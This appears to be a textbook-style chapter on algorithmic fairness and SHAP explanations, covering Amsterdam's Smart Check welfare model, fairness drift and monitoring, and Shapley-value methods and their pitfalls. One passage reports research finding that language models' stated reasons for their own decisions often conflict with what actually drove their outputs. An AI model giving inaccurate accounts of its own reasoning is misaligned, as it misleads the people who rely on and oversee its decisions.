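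To correct the bias, the city reweighted its training data. Among cases that merited investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the opposite for cases that did not merit investigation. On old applications, this nearly eliminated the gap by nationality, but the gap in the share of mistaken flags grew and parents fared worse compared with other applicants. The city then tested the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023.

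| Who decided | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, old applications | Non-Dutch (30% more often) | Men (14% more often) |
| Reweighted model, old applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women (22% more often) |

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which might be expected of a model trained on data in which half the cases were suspicious. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The weights may have overcorrected, because they were correcting for a difference in the old data that was smaller among the new applicants.

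The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a milder account. It reports that the final evaluation found that the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance, but both may be right about bias. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from just below zero to about seven percentage points, so a pilot of that size could hardly have settled whether the model was biased.

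The alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register entry lists the model as out of use, but still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

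### Competing lessons from Amsterdam

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, points out that stopping the pilot also meant returning to caseworkers, whose choices the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold a model to a higher standard than they hold staff.

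Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks no adjustment would have helped. He warned before the pilot that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women worse off, and he doubts that a government should judge people by predictions at all. The Participation Council had long considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory too, and its members wanted the city to address low benefits and official distrust.

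Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more generally that fairness measures are at best diagnostics and that developers should never treat them as constraints. He also complains that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits but do not let outsiders test whether the products predict job performance. Both points apply to Smart Check. The city tuned the model to one fairness measure on old data, and by the journalists' account the finished model did not do its job better than the people it was meant to replace. A model that fails at its purpose is not worth repairing, even if its errors are spread evenly across groups.

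The pilot was small and at least one fault was easy to correct, so it doesn't show that every such model must fail. De Koning's request for more time was reasonable on statistical grounds, but a longer trial would have exposed more applicants to needless investigations. The case for dropping the model was strong because nobody had shown a benefit large enough to justify those investigations.

### Fairness under changed conditions

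Smart Check met the city's fairness target on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 but seems to have missed it in 2023, although the city and the features were the same. One small pilot cannot show how often this happens, but there is reason to expect it from how the fairness measures are calculated.

Suppose a recession reduces the share of group B who would repay from 40% to 30%, while the bank's true and false positive rates stay at 80% and 20%. Equalised odds still holds, but the bank now approves 38% of the group instead of 44%, so the ratio of approval rates drops from 0.79 to 0.68, and precision falls from 73% to 63%. Error rates can change too. If a large local employer moves its staff to irregular contracts, good borrowers may look like bad ones, which would lower the true positive rate for whichever group works there.

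Choosing hospitals by their demographics backfired in Borza and colleagues' intensive-care experiments, possibly because hospitals differ in how staff record illness as well as in their mix of patients. Waller and colleagues add that measured fairness depends on the proportions of positive and negative labels in each group, so a remedy that works on one dataset may fail on another. But when Laufer and colleagues retrained models at random and picked the fairer ones, the improvement sometimes carried over to data they had held back, although held-back data from the same source is an easier test than data from a new year or city.

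### Monitoring after release

A deployer can track some of these changes as they happen. The selection rate in each group is the easiest to track because it requires only the decisions and the applicants' group membership. Laufer and colleagues note that repayment may take years to observe. A bank therefore sees a fall in approvals within weeks but a fall in precision much later. It sees a fall in the true positive rate only if it keeps lending to a few people it would normally refuse. Similarly, a welfare office learns about the applications it would not normally investigate only if it checks a small random sample of them.

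The deployer should also monitor the model's inputs for early warnings. If the share of applicants with irregular contracts doubles, the bank should re-test the model before defaults occur. Where staff can overrule the score, the deployer should record how often they do so for each group, since a fair score can still lead to unfair decisions.

Monitoring has to cover more groups than the one the developer set out to help. Amsterdam's reweighting targeted nationality, and the journalists found the added harm to parents, a group the city had not tested. Combinations such as migrant women matter too, but their small numbers make changes harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in group B's approval rate from 44% to 40%, the bank needs about 2,400 applicants from that group before the change and as many after it. Monthly checks also increase the risk of false alarms. Twelve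 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one in a year when nothing has changed.

The deployer should therefore decide in advance how large a gap will trigger a review, how large a gap will lead it to suspend the model, and who has the authority to do so. It also needs a baseline for comparison. Amsterdam had measured its caseworkers' errors before its pilot, which few organisations do. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, but the Pulitzer Center describes a human review of the same applications. Sending a random share of cases through the old process throughout a trial would show whether a new disparity comes from the model or from a change in who is applying.

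## How does SHAP explain a prediction?

Monitoring can show a bank that its approval rate has dropped, but not why the model gave one applicant a low score. If the model is a short weighted sum, an analyst can find the reason in the weights. But many models combine hundreds of decision trees and have no single weight for income or debt. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. A feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in the output. The best-known feature attributions come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods based on a game theory rule for dividing money.

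### Dividing a joint gain

Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953, and it has since become central to cooperative game theory (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). Suppose Ana would earn $10,000 alone, Ben $20,000 alone, and the two together $50,000. If Ana starts and Ben joins her, he adds $40,000. If Ben starts and Ana joins him, she adds $30,000. Shapley's rule averages what each person adds over the two orders, so Ana gets ($10,000 + $30,000) / 2 = $20,000 and Ben gets ($20,000 + $40,000) / 2 = $30,000. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

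For any number of players, the Shapley value of player i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of players, and the sum runs over every group S without i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of players in S, and v(S) is what S would earn by itself. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first bracket is the probability that, when all n players arrive in random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i. The players before i can be ordered in |S|! ways and those after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, so this probability is the product of the two counts divided by n!, the number of possible orders.

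SHAP treats the features as players in a cooperative game. The gain to divide among them is the difference between this person's score and the average score. The value of a set of features S, written v(S), is the model's output if only those features were known.

### A credit score, step by step

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100 using income (I), debt (D) and postcode (P). The average score is 50, and one applicant scores 40. The table gives the applicant's score when only some of the features are known.

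| Known features | None | I | D | P | I, D | I, P | D, P | I, D, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 55 | 50 | 35 | 40 |

Three features can arrive in six orders. In each order, a feature's contribution is the change in score when it arrives.

| Order | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, P | 60 − 50 = +10 | 55 − 60 = −5 | 40 − 55 = −15 |
| I, P, D | 60 − 50 = +10 | 40 − 50 = −10 | 50 − 60 = −10 |
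| D, I, P | 55 − 40 = +15 | 40 − 50 = −10 | 40 − 55 = −15 |
| D, P, I | 40 − 35 = +5 | 40 − 50 = −10 | 35 − 40 = −5 |
| P, I, D | 50 − 45 = +5 | 40 − 50 = −10 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| P, D, I | 40 − 35 = +5 | 35 − 45 = −10 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| Average | 50 / 6 = +8.33 | −55 / 6 = −9.17 | −55 / 6 = −9.17 |

On average, income raised the applicant's score by 8.33 points, and debt and postcode each lowered it by 9.17. Apart from rounding, these contributions sum to −10, the applicant's distance from the average score. Each contribution is averaged over the possible orders of adding the three features, because a feature's effect depends on which others are already known. Postcode lowers this applicant's score by 15 points when it is added after income and debt, but by only 5 when it is added first.

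### Why divide it this way?

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties. Each has a meaning for a model.

- Efficiency: the values sum to the whole gain. The contributions account for all 10 points between this applicant and the average.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group of the others get the same value. Two features that affect the score in exactly the same way therefore get equal shares.
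- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets zero. A feature gets zero if knowing it never changes v.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, so are the players' values. If a model's score is the sum of 500 trees, the lender can explain each tree separately and add up the results.

Debt and postcode have equal values in the example because their average contributions happen to be equal. Symmetry does not explain this, since debt alone lowers the score by 10 and postcode alone lowers it by 5.

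Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, outline why no other rule satisfies all four properties. Any v can be broken into amounts that appear only when every member of a group is present. In the example, income alone adds +10, debt −10 and postcode −5. Income and debt together add a further +5, income and postcode −5, debt and postcode 0, and all three together −5. The dummy property gives non-members no share of a group's amount, and symmetry and efficiency require the members to split it equally. Additivity then makes each feature's attribution the sum of its shares. Income gets 10 + 2.5 − 2.5 − 1.67 = 8.33, as before.

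Other rules violate at least one property. The Banzhaf value, for example, weights every group S equally. For this applicant it gives +8.75, −8.75 and −8.75, which sum to −8.75 and leave 1.25 points unexplained.

SHAP's founding paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), reaches the same formula from a slightly different set of properties. One of them, consistency, requires that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every group of other features as before. Some older methods fail this test. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two models of disease risk. The first gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. The second is the same but adds 10 for anyone with a cough. All four combinations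 of symptoms are equally common.

An earlier method for trees follows the path of a patient with both symptoms and assigns each question the change in average risk that its answer brings. In the first tree, the fever question comes first, and cough gets 40 points. In the second, the cough question comes first, and cough gets only 25 points, although it matters more in this tree. The SHAP value for cough rises from 30 to 35. The researchers also showed the first model to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points above the average risk between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, as in SHAP. This is modest support for SHAP, since a division that seems natural with two symptoms may not seem natural with fifty features.

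### What does it mean for a feature to be unknown?

The credit example assumed that the applicant would score 60 if only income were known. But the lender's model needs all three features to produce a score, so someone has to choose a rule for what to enter for debt and postcode. This rule is called the value function.

One option is to enter a fixed value, such as zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows how arbitrary this can be with a model that uses height, weight and gender. If the data record men as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of zero. If the data record men as 1, and the model's weights change so that everyone's prediction stays the same, it gets −10.

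More commonly, the program uses background data, a set of reference cases. It keeps the applicant's income, copies debt and postcode from one background case, runs the model, and repeats this for every case. The average output is v({I}). The explanation compares the applicant with whichever cases are in the background data. If these are all past applicants, who average 50, the contributions sum to −10. If they are only approved applicants, who might average 70, the contributions sum to −30 and explain why this applicant fell below the average for people who got loans.

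Copying debt and postcode from any case ignores how they relate to income. The alternative is to copy them only from cases with an income similar to the applicant's. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this choice matters, using a model that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, but simply outputs x₁. Both inputs are either 0 or 1, each with a mean of 0.5, and x₂ always equals x₁. The case to explain is (1, 1).

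| | Filling in x₁ independently of x₂ | Respecting their correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Value of x₁ | (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25 |
| Value of x₂ | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 | (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25 |

The columns differ only when x₂ alone is known. In the first column, x₁ is filled in independently of x₂ and is 0 half the time, so the average output stays at 0.5. The second column takes the correlation into account. Since x₁ must be 1 when x₂ is 1, the expected output is 1, and x₂ gets half the total although the model never uses it. This does not break the dummy property, which applies to v and not to the model, because knowing x₂ changes v in the second column.

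Independent filling has a weakness too, because it runs the model on combinations such as (0, 1) that never occur, and a more complicated model may give strange predictions for them.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each approach suits a different question. Filling in features independently is "true to the model" because it credits only the features the model uses, while respecting correlations is "true to the data" because it spreads credit across all features that carry the same information.

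They tested the first kind of question on records from LendingClub, an online lender. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average applicant's value. Predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from independent filling. However, the test favoured that method because the model was linear on the scale they measured, so the SHAP value from independent filling exactly equals the change from replacing a feature with its average.

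For the second kind of question, the experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The first model tended to pick one gene from a correlated set and ignore the rest. With that model, SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes when it filled in values for left-out genes using their correlations with the others than when it filled them in independently. But independent filling also improved with a second model that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting the second model took seconds, while estimating the correlations for the other method took six hours.

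The "true to the data" approach can even give a value to a feature that is not in the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model but still received a value because it is correlated with the features that were. A bank that has deleted race from its model could use this approach to look for proxies, though the researchers note that a simple check of correlations can also find them. The approach could confuse a refused applicant, because it might list a characteristic that the bank's model does not contain.

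Much SHAP software mixes the two ideas. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by filling in unknown features in a way that respects their correlations with the known ones. Because that is hard to compute, they approximated it by filling in the unknown features independently of the known ones. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the correct definition and that efforts to make it respect correlations are a mistake. Their argument is persuasive when the question is how a particular model reached its output, but less so when a researcher wants to learn about the world and would accept any accurate model. Anyone who reports SHAP values should therefore state which value function and background data they used.

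### KernelSHAP

Calculating Shapley values directly requires computing v for every possible group of features. Twenty features form about a million groups, so with 100 background cases, explaining one applicant takes about 105 million runs of the model. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, estimates the Shapley values from a sample of groups.

1. Choose the background cases. A hundred is common, according to Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*.
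2. Draw a sample of groups of features to treat as known, or use all of them if there are few enough.
3. For each group S, fill in the other features from every background case, run the model and average the outputs to get v(S).
4. Give each group the weight w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)], where C(n, |S|) is the number of groups of that size.
5. Find the values φᵢ that minimize the sum over all sampled groups of w(S) × [v(S) − φ₀ − Σφᵢ]², where the inner sum covers the features in S. φ₀ is fixed at the average output, and φ₀ plus all the φᵢ must equal the applicant's score.

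The last step is a weighted version of the least squares method used to train the loan model. Lundberg and Lee proved that it gives the exact Shapley values when all groups are included. In the credit example, each of the six groups of one or two features has a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns +8.33, −9.17 and −9.17.

With more features, the weights differ. With ten features, a group of one has 70 times the weight of a group of five. A single feature's effect is easiest to see in very small and very large groups (*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, 2026).

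KernelSHAP is slow. In a test by Hwang and colleagues with ten features, 1,024 groups and 100 background cases, explaining 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. The results also depend on which groups and background cases the program samples, so a second run can give different values.

### TreeSHAP

The structure of decision trees allows a much faster calculation. A tree sends each person through a series of questions, such as whether income is above $40,000, to an endpoint, or leaf, that holds a score. The original version of TreeSHAP uses the tree itself to handle unknown features.

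1. Start at the first question with a group S of known features.
2. If the question is about a known feature, follow the applicant's answer.
3. If it is about an unknown feature, follow both branches and weight each by the share of training cases that took it.
4. Add up the scores of the leaves reached, multiplied by their weights, to get v(S).

In the first disease model, suppose we know only that the patient has a cough. Half the training cases had a fever, so the leaves with risks of 0 and 80 each get half the weight, which gives v = 40.

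Repeating these steps for every group would take time proportional to T × L × 2ⁿ, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and n the number of features. TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree once. At each branch it records the proportion of groups of each size that would reach it, and at each leaf it uses these proportions to divide the score among the features on the path. This takes time proportional to T × L × D², where D is the maximum depth of a tree. With 100 features and a depth of 10, this reduces the factor of 2ⁿ, about 10³⁰, to a D² of 100. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

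This version of TreeSHAP uses no sampling, so it always gives the same values for the same tree and applicant. But it only approximates the approach that accounts for correlations. If a tree's only question is "is x₁ equal to 1?", the program can't use x₂ to choose a branch, so it gives x₁ a value of 0.5 and x₂ a value of 0. Accounting for the correlation would give each 0.25. A later version, interventional TreeSHAP, fills in unknown features from background data, independently of the known ones, and calculates the resulting values exactly. Its running time grows with the number of background cases.

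### Linear models and LIME

For a linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, independent filling needs no simulation because the SHAP value of feature i is wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ). Suppose a model subtracts half a point for every $1,000 of debt. If the applicant owes $30,000 and the average applicant owes $12,000, debt contributes −0.5 × 18 = −9 points. The starting point φ₀ is the average score. Lundberg and Lee give it as b, which is correct only if the weighted averages of the features sum to zero.

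LIME, a method published a year before SHAP, also explains one prediction by fitting a simple model. It creates many altered versions of the applicant's record, runs the original model on them and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting versions close to the real record more heavily. KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression but derives how heavily to count each version from Shapley's properties, whereas LIME uses a rule of thumb. LIME's contributions therefore need not add up to the score. However, LIME penalizes complexity, which can produce a shorter list of reasons. A user who only wants a rough picture of the model near one case may not need exact sums.

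### From one person to the whole model

A SHAP chart for one person usually starts at the average score and adds a bar for each feature until it reaches that person's score. For the credit applicant, the bars would run from 50 up to 58.33, then down to 49.17 and finally to 40.

To summarize a model, software calculates SHAP values for many people and combines them. The usual bar chart shows the average size of each feature's values, ignoring the sign, because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel out. This can hide large effects on a minority. Suppose postcode lowers the scores of 10% of applicants by 9 points and raises everyone else's by 1, while income moves every score up or down by 3. The average size is 1.8 for postcode and 3 for income, so postcode looks less important even though it affects one applicant in ten three times as much as income does.

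A summary plot avoids this problem by showing a dot for each person on each feature's line. The dot's colour shows whether the feature is high or low for that person. Lundberg and colleagues made one for a model of deaths over 20 years among 9,932 Americans. Age had the largest overall effect. Blood pressure had little effect for most people but a large one for the few whose blood pressure was very high.

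A dependence plot shows one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the same study, people with the same blood pressure had different SHAP values for it, and colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised predicted risk more for younger people. SHAP interaction values measure such joint effects. In the credit example, income and debt together add 55 − 60 − 40 + 50 = 5 points more than the sum of their separate effects when postcode is unknown, and 40 − 50 − 35 + 45 = 0 points more when it is known. The average is 2.5 points, which is split equally between income and debt.

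Readers of these charts need to check the units, because many classification models add up log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and convert them to a probability only at the end. A SHAP value of −0.5 in log odds lowers a 76% chance of repayment to 66%, but a 95% chance only to 92%. The charts show what drives the model's output, even when that output is wrong. A feature can have large SHAP values because the model relies on it by mistake.

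### Where SHAP is used in 2026

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, call Shapley values the de facto standard for models that use tables of data. Organisations in lending, healthcare and public services use such explanations to justify decisions to the people affected, guide human reviewers and show that they comply with regulations, according to Hwang and colleagues. Researchers also use Shapley values to test whether a model treats groups differently, as Ferrara (2026) does in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

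Payment fraud is a typical case. In the system that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied, an analyst sees the model's score, a bar chart of Shapley values and a few written reasons based on them, and decides whether the transaction is risky. KernelSHAP is too slow for such systems, which have to respond within milliseconds, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the Shapley values directly. Most of the computing then happens before the system goes live, but the predicted values have some approximation error.

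### Language models as screeners

SHAP can also explain a language model that screens people, most easily when the input is a short list of facts. For *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), researchers described loan applications to a language model and asked it for a probability of default. They calculated SHAP values by changing the facts in the description, as they would for any other model.

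SHAP values offer a way to check the reasons a language model gives for its own decisions. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares SHAP values with models' stated reasons for decisions based on financial tables, and finds that they often conflict on whether a feature raised or lowered the score. When they conflict, the SHAP values are better evidence of what affected the output, because they come from changing the input and observing the result.

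Free text is harder to explain because a 500-word CV has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible groups of words, most of which make no sense as a CV. An employer could treat each of eight sections as one feature, which leaves 256 versions to run, but would still have to decide what to put in place of an unknown section. If the program deletes the employment history, the model may score the candidate as someone who has never worked. Copying the section from another candidate's CV avoids the gap but can create contradictions, such as a job that began before the candidate left school. *Shapley in Context* (2026) proves that Shapley values with a fixed baseline have several desirable properties for financial text, but the proofs do not show which baseline suits a CV.

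A language model's scores can also vary at random, so the same CV may get a 7 on one run and a 6 on the next. If the program asks for a fresh score each time it needs v(S), the contributions may no longer add up to the total. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that storing the first answer for each group and reusing it restores efficiency, symmetry and the dummy property. The contributions then add up, but they describe one set of random answers, and a new set could give different contributions. An employer can reduce this problem by averaging several scores for each version, which requires several times as many model runs, or by using the model's probability of answering "accept" where the supplier makes it available.

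## When are SHAP values misleading?

A SHAP value measures a feature's average contribution to the gap between one person's score and the average score in the background data. Readers of SHAP charts often want to know something else, such as whether a feature mattered at all or what the person should change. Even an exact SHAP value can mislead them on both questions, and many SHAP values are only estimates.

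### A feature that matters can get zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents small models in which SHAP assigns zero importance to the only feature that matters. One has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the following outputs.

| | Input 2 = 0 | Input 2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Input 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the case to explain, both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. Switching input 2 to 0 leaves the output unchanged, but switching input 1 to 0 raises it to 1.5. If all four combinations of inputs are equally common, the average output is 0.75, and SHAP divides the 0.25 difference between this output and the average among the two inputs. The average output is 1 when input 1 is 1, and 1.25 when input 2 is 1.

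| Order | Contribution of input 1 | Contribution of input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, then input 2 | 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Input 2, then input 1 | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = +0.5 |
| SHAP value (average) | 0 | +0.25 |

Input 1 raises the expected output by 0.25 when it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 when it comes second, so its contributions cancel and input 2 gets all the credit. In another of the models, which has three inputs, the only input that matters gets a SHAP value of 0, while the other two get 0.08 and −0.5. Létoffé and colleagues also constructed a model with the same problem whose inputs and output are continuous, so the problem is not limited to yes/no features.

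Their definition of relevance comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at this person's values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. In the example, input 1 is sufficient by itself, so input 2 is irrelevant. Similarly, if a lender refuses everyone who is bankrupt, income is irrelevant to the refusal of a bankrupt applicant who would otherwise have been approved. This is true even though the model uses income to score applicants who are not bankrupt. When the output is a continuous score, the analyst also has to choose how small a change counts as no change.

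The proposed repair keeps Shapley's rule but replaces the value function. A group of features is worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not. In the example, input 1 is worth 1 with or without input 2, and input 2 is worth 0 by itself, so input 1 gets 1 and input 2 gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues proved that under this rule a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

The software nuSHAP often ranks features very differently from SHAP. On a scale from 0 (no overlap among the leading features) to 1 (a perfect match), average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree on a small dataset to 0 for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits.

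This repair is impractical to apply exactly to a complex model, because proving that a group of features is sufficient means showing that no combination of values for the other features changes the output. For such models nuSHAP checks only a sample of cases, so "sufficient" then means that the sample contains no counterexample. The new value function also depends only on whether the output is guaranteed to stay the same, not on the size of an effect, so a feature that could change a score by 40 points may get no more credit than one that could change it by 2.

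Critics of Shapley values largely accept the defence that the fault lies in the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025), which introduces the value function based on sufficiency, attributes the flaws "solely" to the usual choice of function, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes several replacements. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) add that Shapley's rule gives zero to a feature that never contributes, but that a feature can also get zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. They do not claim that such cancellation is common in real applications.

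*InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends checking how much a feature's SHAP value varies across all inputs before concluding that the feature has no effect. In the two-input model, input 1 has a SHAP value of 0 whenever input 2 is 1, but +0.5 or −0.5 when input 2 is 0. A developer who looked at all four cases would see that input 1 matters, but the applicant in the first case, who sees only one chart, would not. The objection is therefore decisive against telling an applicant that a feature with a value of zero played no part, but much weaker against using SHAP to describe how a person's score came to differ from the average.

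### Credit for features that add nothing

The opposite complaint is that Shapley values assign importance to features that are merely correlated with an important one. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, simulated an outcome that depends on only one of two features whose correlation is 0.6. A Shapley-based measure of predictive importance still assigned some importance to the other feature. As a minimum requirement, they propose that a feature should get zero importance if and only if it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide.

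That requirement suits a scientist who wants to discard useless measurements, but it could mislead an auditor looking for proxies. Suppose surname and postcode reveal a borrower's ethnic origin almost equally well. Each adds almost nothing once the other is in the model, so both would get scores close to zero, and the auditor might miss them. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) argue that shared information is redundant for someone selecting features, but that someone interpreting a model may want to credit every feature that carries the signal.

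The same ambiguity affects claims about fairness. Raskutti and colleagues show that demographic parity is one kind of irrelevance, in which a protected attribute provides no information about the model's decision. A SHAP value of zero for race does not establish demographic parity. If the bank has deleted race from the model and fills in unknown features independently, race gets a value of zero no matter how much approval rates differ between groups.

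### Clues that are not causes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who ignores instructions and eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified example, the test result follows this formula:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

The diabetes variable is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for everyone else. Breakfast carbohydrates average 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25 grams, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. What a patient ate that morning is unrelated to whether they have diabetes.

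Suppose the test result is 130. By Bayes' rule, that result alone implies an 18% chance of diabetes. If the patient ate 80 grams of carbohydrates at breakfast, the meal accounts for most of the excess glucose and the chance drops to 1%. If the patient ate only 40 grams, the chance rises to 87%. Without the test result, knowing what the patient ate doesn't change the chance of diabetes. SHAP averages the effect of adding carbohydrates before the test result and after it, so carbohydrates get about (0 − 17) / 2 = −8 percentage points for the large breakfast and (0 + 69) / 2 = +34 for the small one. On a chart of many patients, a large breakfast would seem to protect people from diabetes.

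This happens because breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose. Among people with the same test result, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, even though the two are unrelated in the whole population. Statisticians call this collider bias, where the "collider" is the variable that both causes affect, in this case glucose. Collider bias can also reverse a real relationship. In a second simulation, patients with a high body mass index (BMI) were more likely to have diabetes, but the SHAP values for high BMI were mostly negative once the model also included two measures of blood sugar.

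Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley, changes how the other features enter the calculation. If S is the set of features already known, feature j contributes

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where Y is the outcome, Xⱼ is feature j, and do(S) means that someone sets the features in S to their values by intervention. If a doctor could set a patient's glucose to 130 directly, that number would reveal nothing about breakfast or diabetes, and breakfast would get zero. Glucose keeps its credit, including the credit for being more informative once the doctor knows about breakfast. In the BMI example, cc-Shapley restored the expected positive sign.

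The method requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and it assumes that no hidden factor affects several of them at once. A bank rarely has such a diagram for income, debt, postcode and repayment. The method also requires fitting two models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features, so Martin and Haufe do not yet offer it as a practical replacement for SHAP when there are many features.

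SHAP's values in the breakfast example correctly describe the prediction, because a good model should discount a high glucose result after a large breakfast. If an analyst removed breakfast because its sign looked absurd, the model would give every patient with a result of 130 the same 18% chance of diabetes, whether their true chance was 1% or 87%. But it is a mistake to read the sign as a fact about what causes diabetes. Other explanation methods can be misread in the same way. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME and counterfactual explanations, alongside SHAP, among the methods that assign importance to features with no statistical link to the outcome.

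### Why an attribution is poor advice

An applicant who sees a large negative SHAP value for debt will ask what would happen if they paid some of it off. They cannot learn this from the SHAP value, because it is calculated by comparing their debt with the debts in the background data, not with the slightly smaller debt they could manage.

People also cannot always change one feature without changing others. If the patient in the breakfast example had eaten 40 more grams of carbohydrates, the formula would have added 16 to the glucose result. The best prediction depends on glucose minus 0.4 times carbohydrates, so it would not have changed, even though large breakfasts have negative SHAP values. Similarly, an applicant who repays a debt out of savings lowers both, and the lower savings may hurt the applicant's score more than the lower debt helps it.

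A change that improves the score may also have no effect on the real outcome. Someone who moves to a postcode with a better repayment record gets a higher score but is no more able to repay. To give useful advice, a lender has to know how the model responds to a specific change, which other features will change with it, and whether the change affects repayment.

### Different runs, different reasons

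SHAP can give different reasons for the same model and applicant each time it runs. Hwang and colleagues measured how often this happens on four datasets: 988 German loan applicants, 392 patients tested for diabetes, 45,960 people in American census data, and 45,000 borrowers from a credit-scoring competition called Give Me Some Credit. They explained each test case five times, drawing a new set of 100 background cases each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

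A neural network predicted a 94% chance that one German loan applicant was a bad risk. In one run of the explanation method, the leading reasons were the size of the loan, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history. The two lists don't overlap, although the model, applicant and prediction were the same.

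That applicant was an extreme case. The table shows how often the top feature changed for the same type of network when the researchers drew background cases at random.

| Dataset | People tested | Top feature not the same in all five runs | Pairs of runs with different top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

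The SHAP values usually changed very little, but several features had similar SHAP values, so a small error could change their ranking. Only 6.7% of the Give Me Some Credit borrowers had serious repayment problems, which probably made most SHAP values small and close together. If two features contribute 0.055 and 0.050, an analyst can treat them as tied. But a lender that tells applicants only the main reason for a refusal may give a different reason depending on the run.

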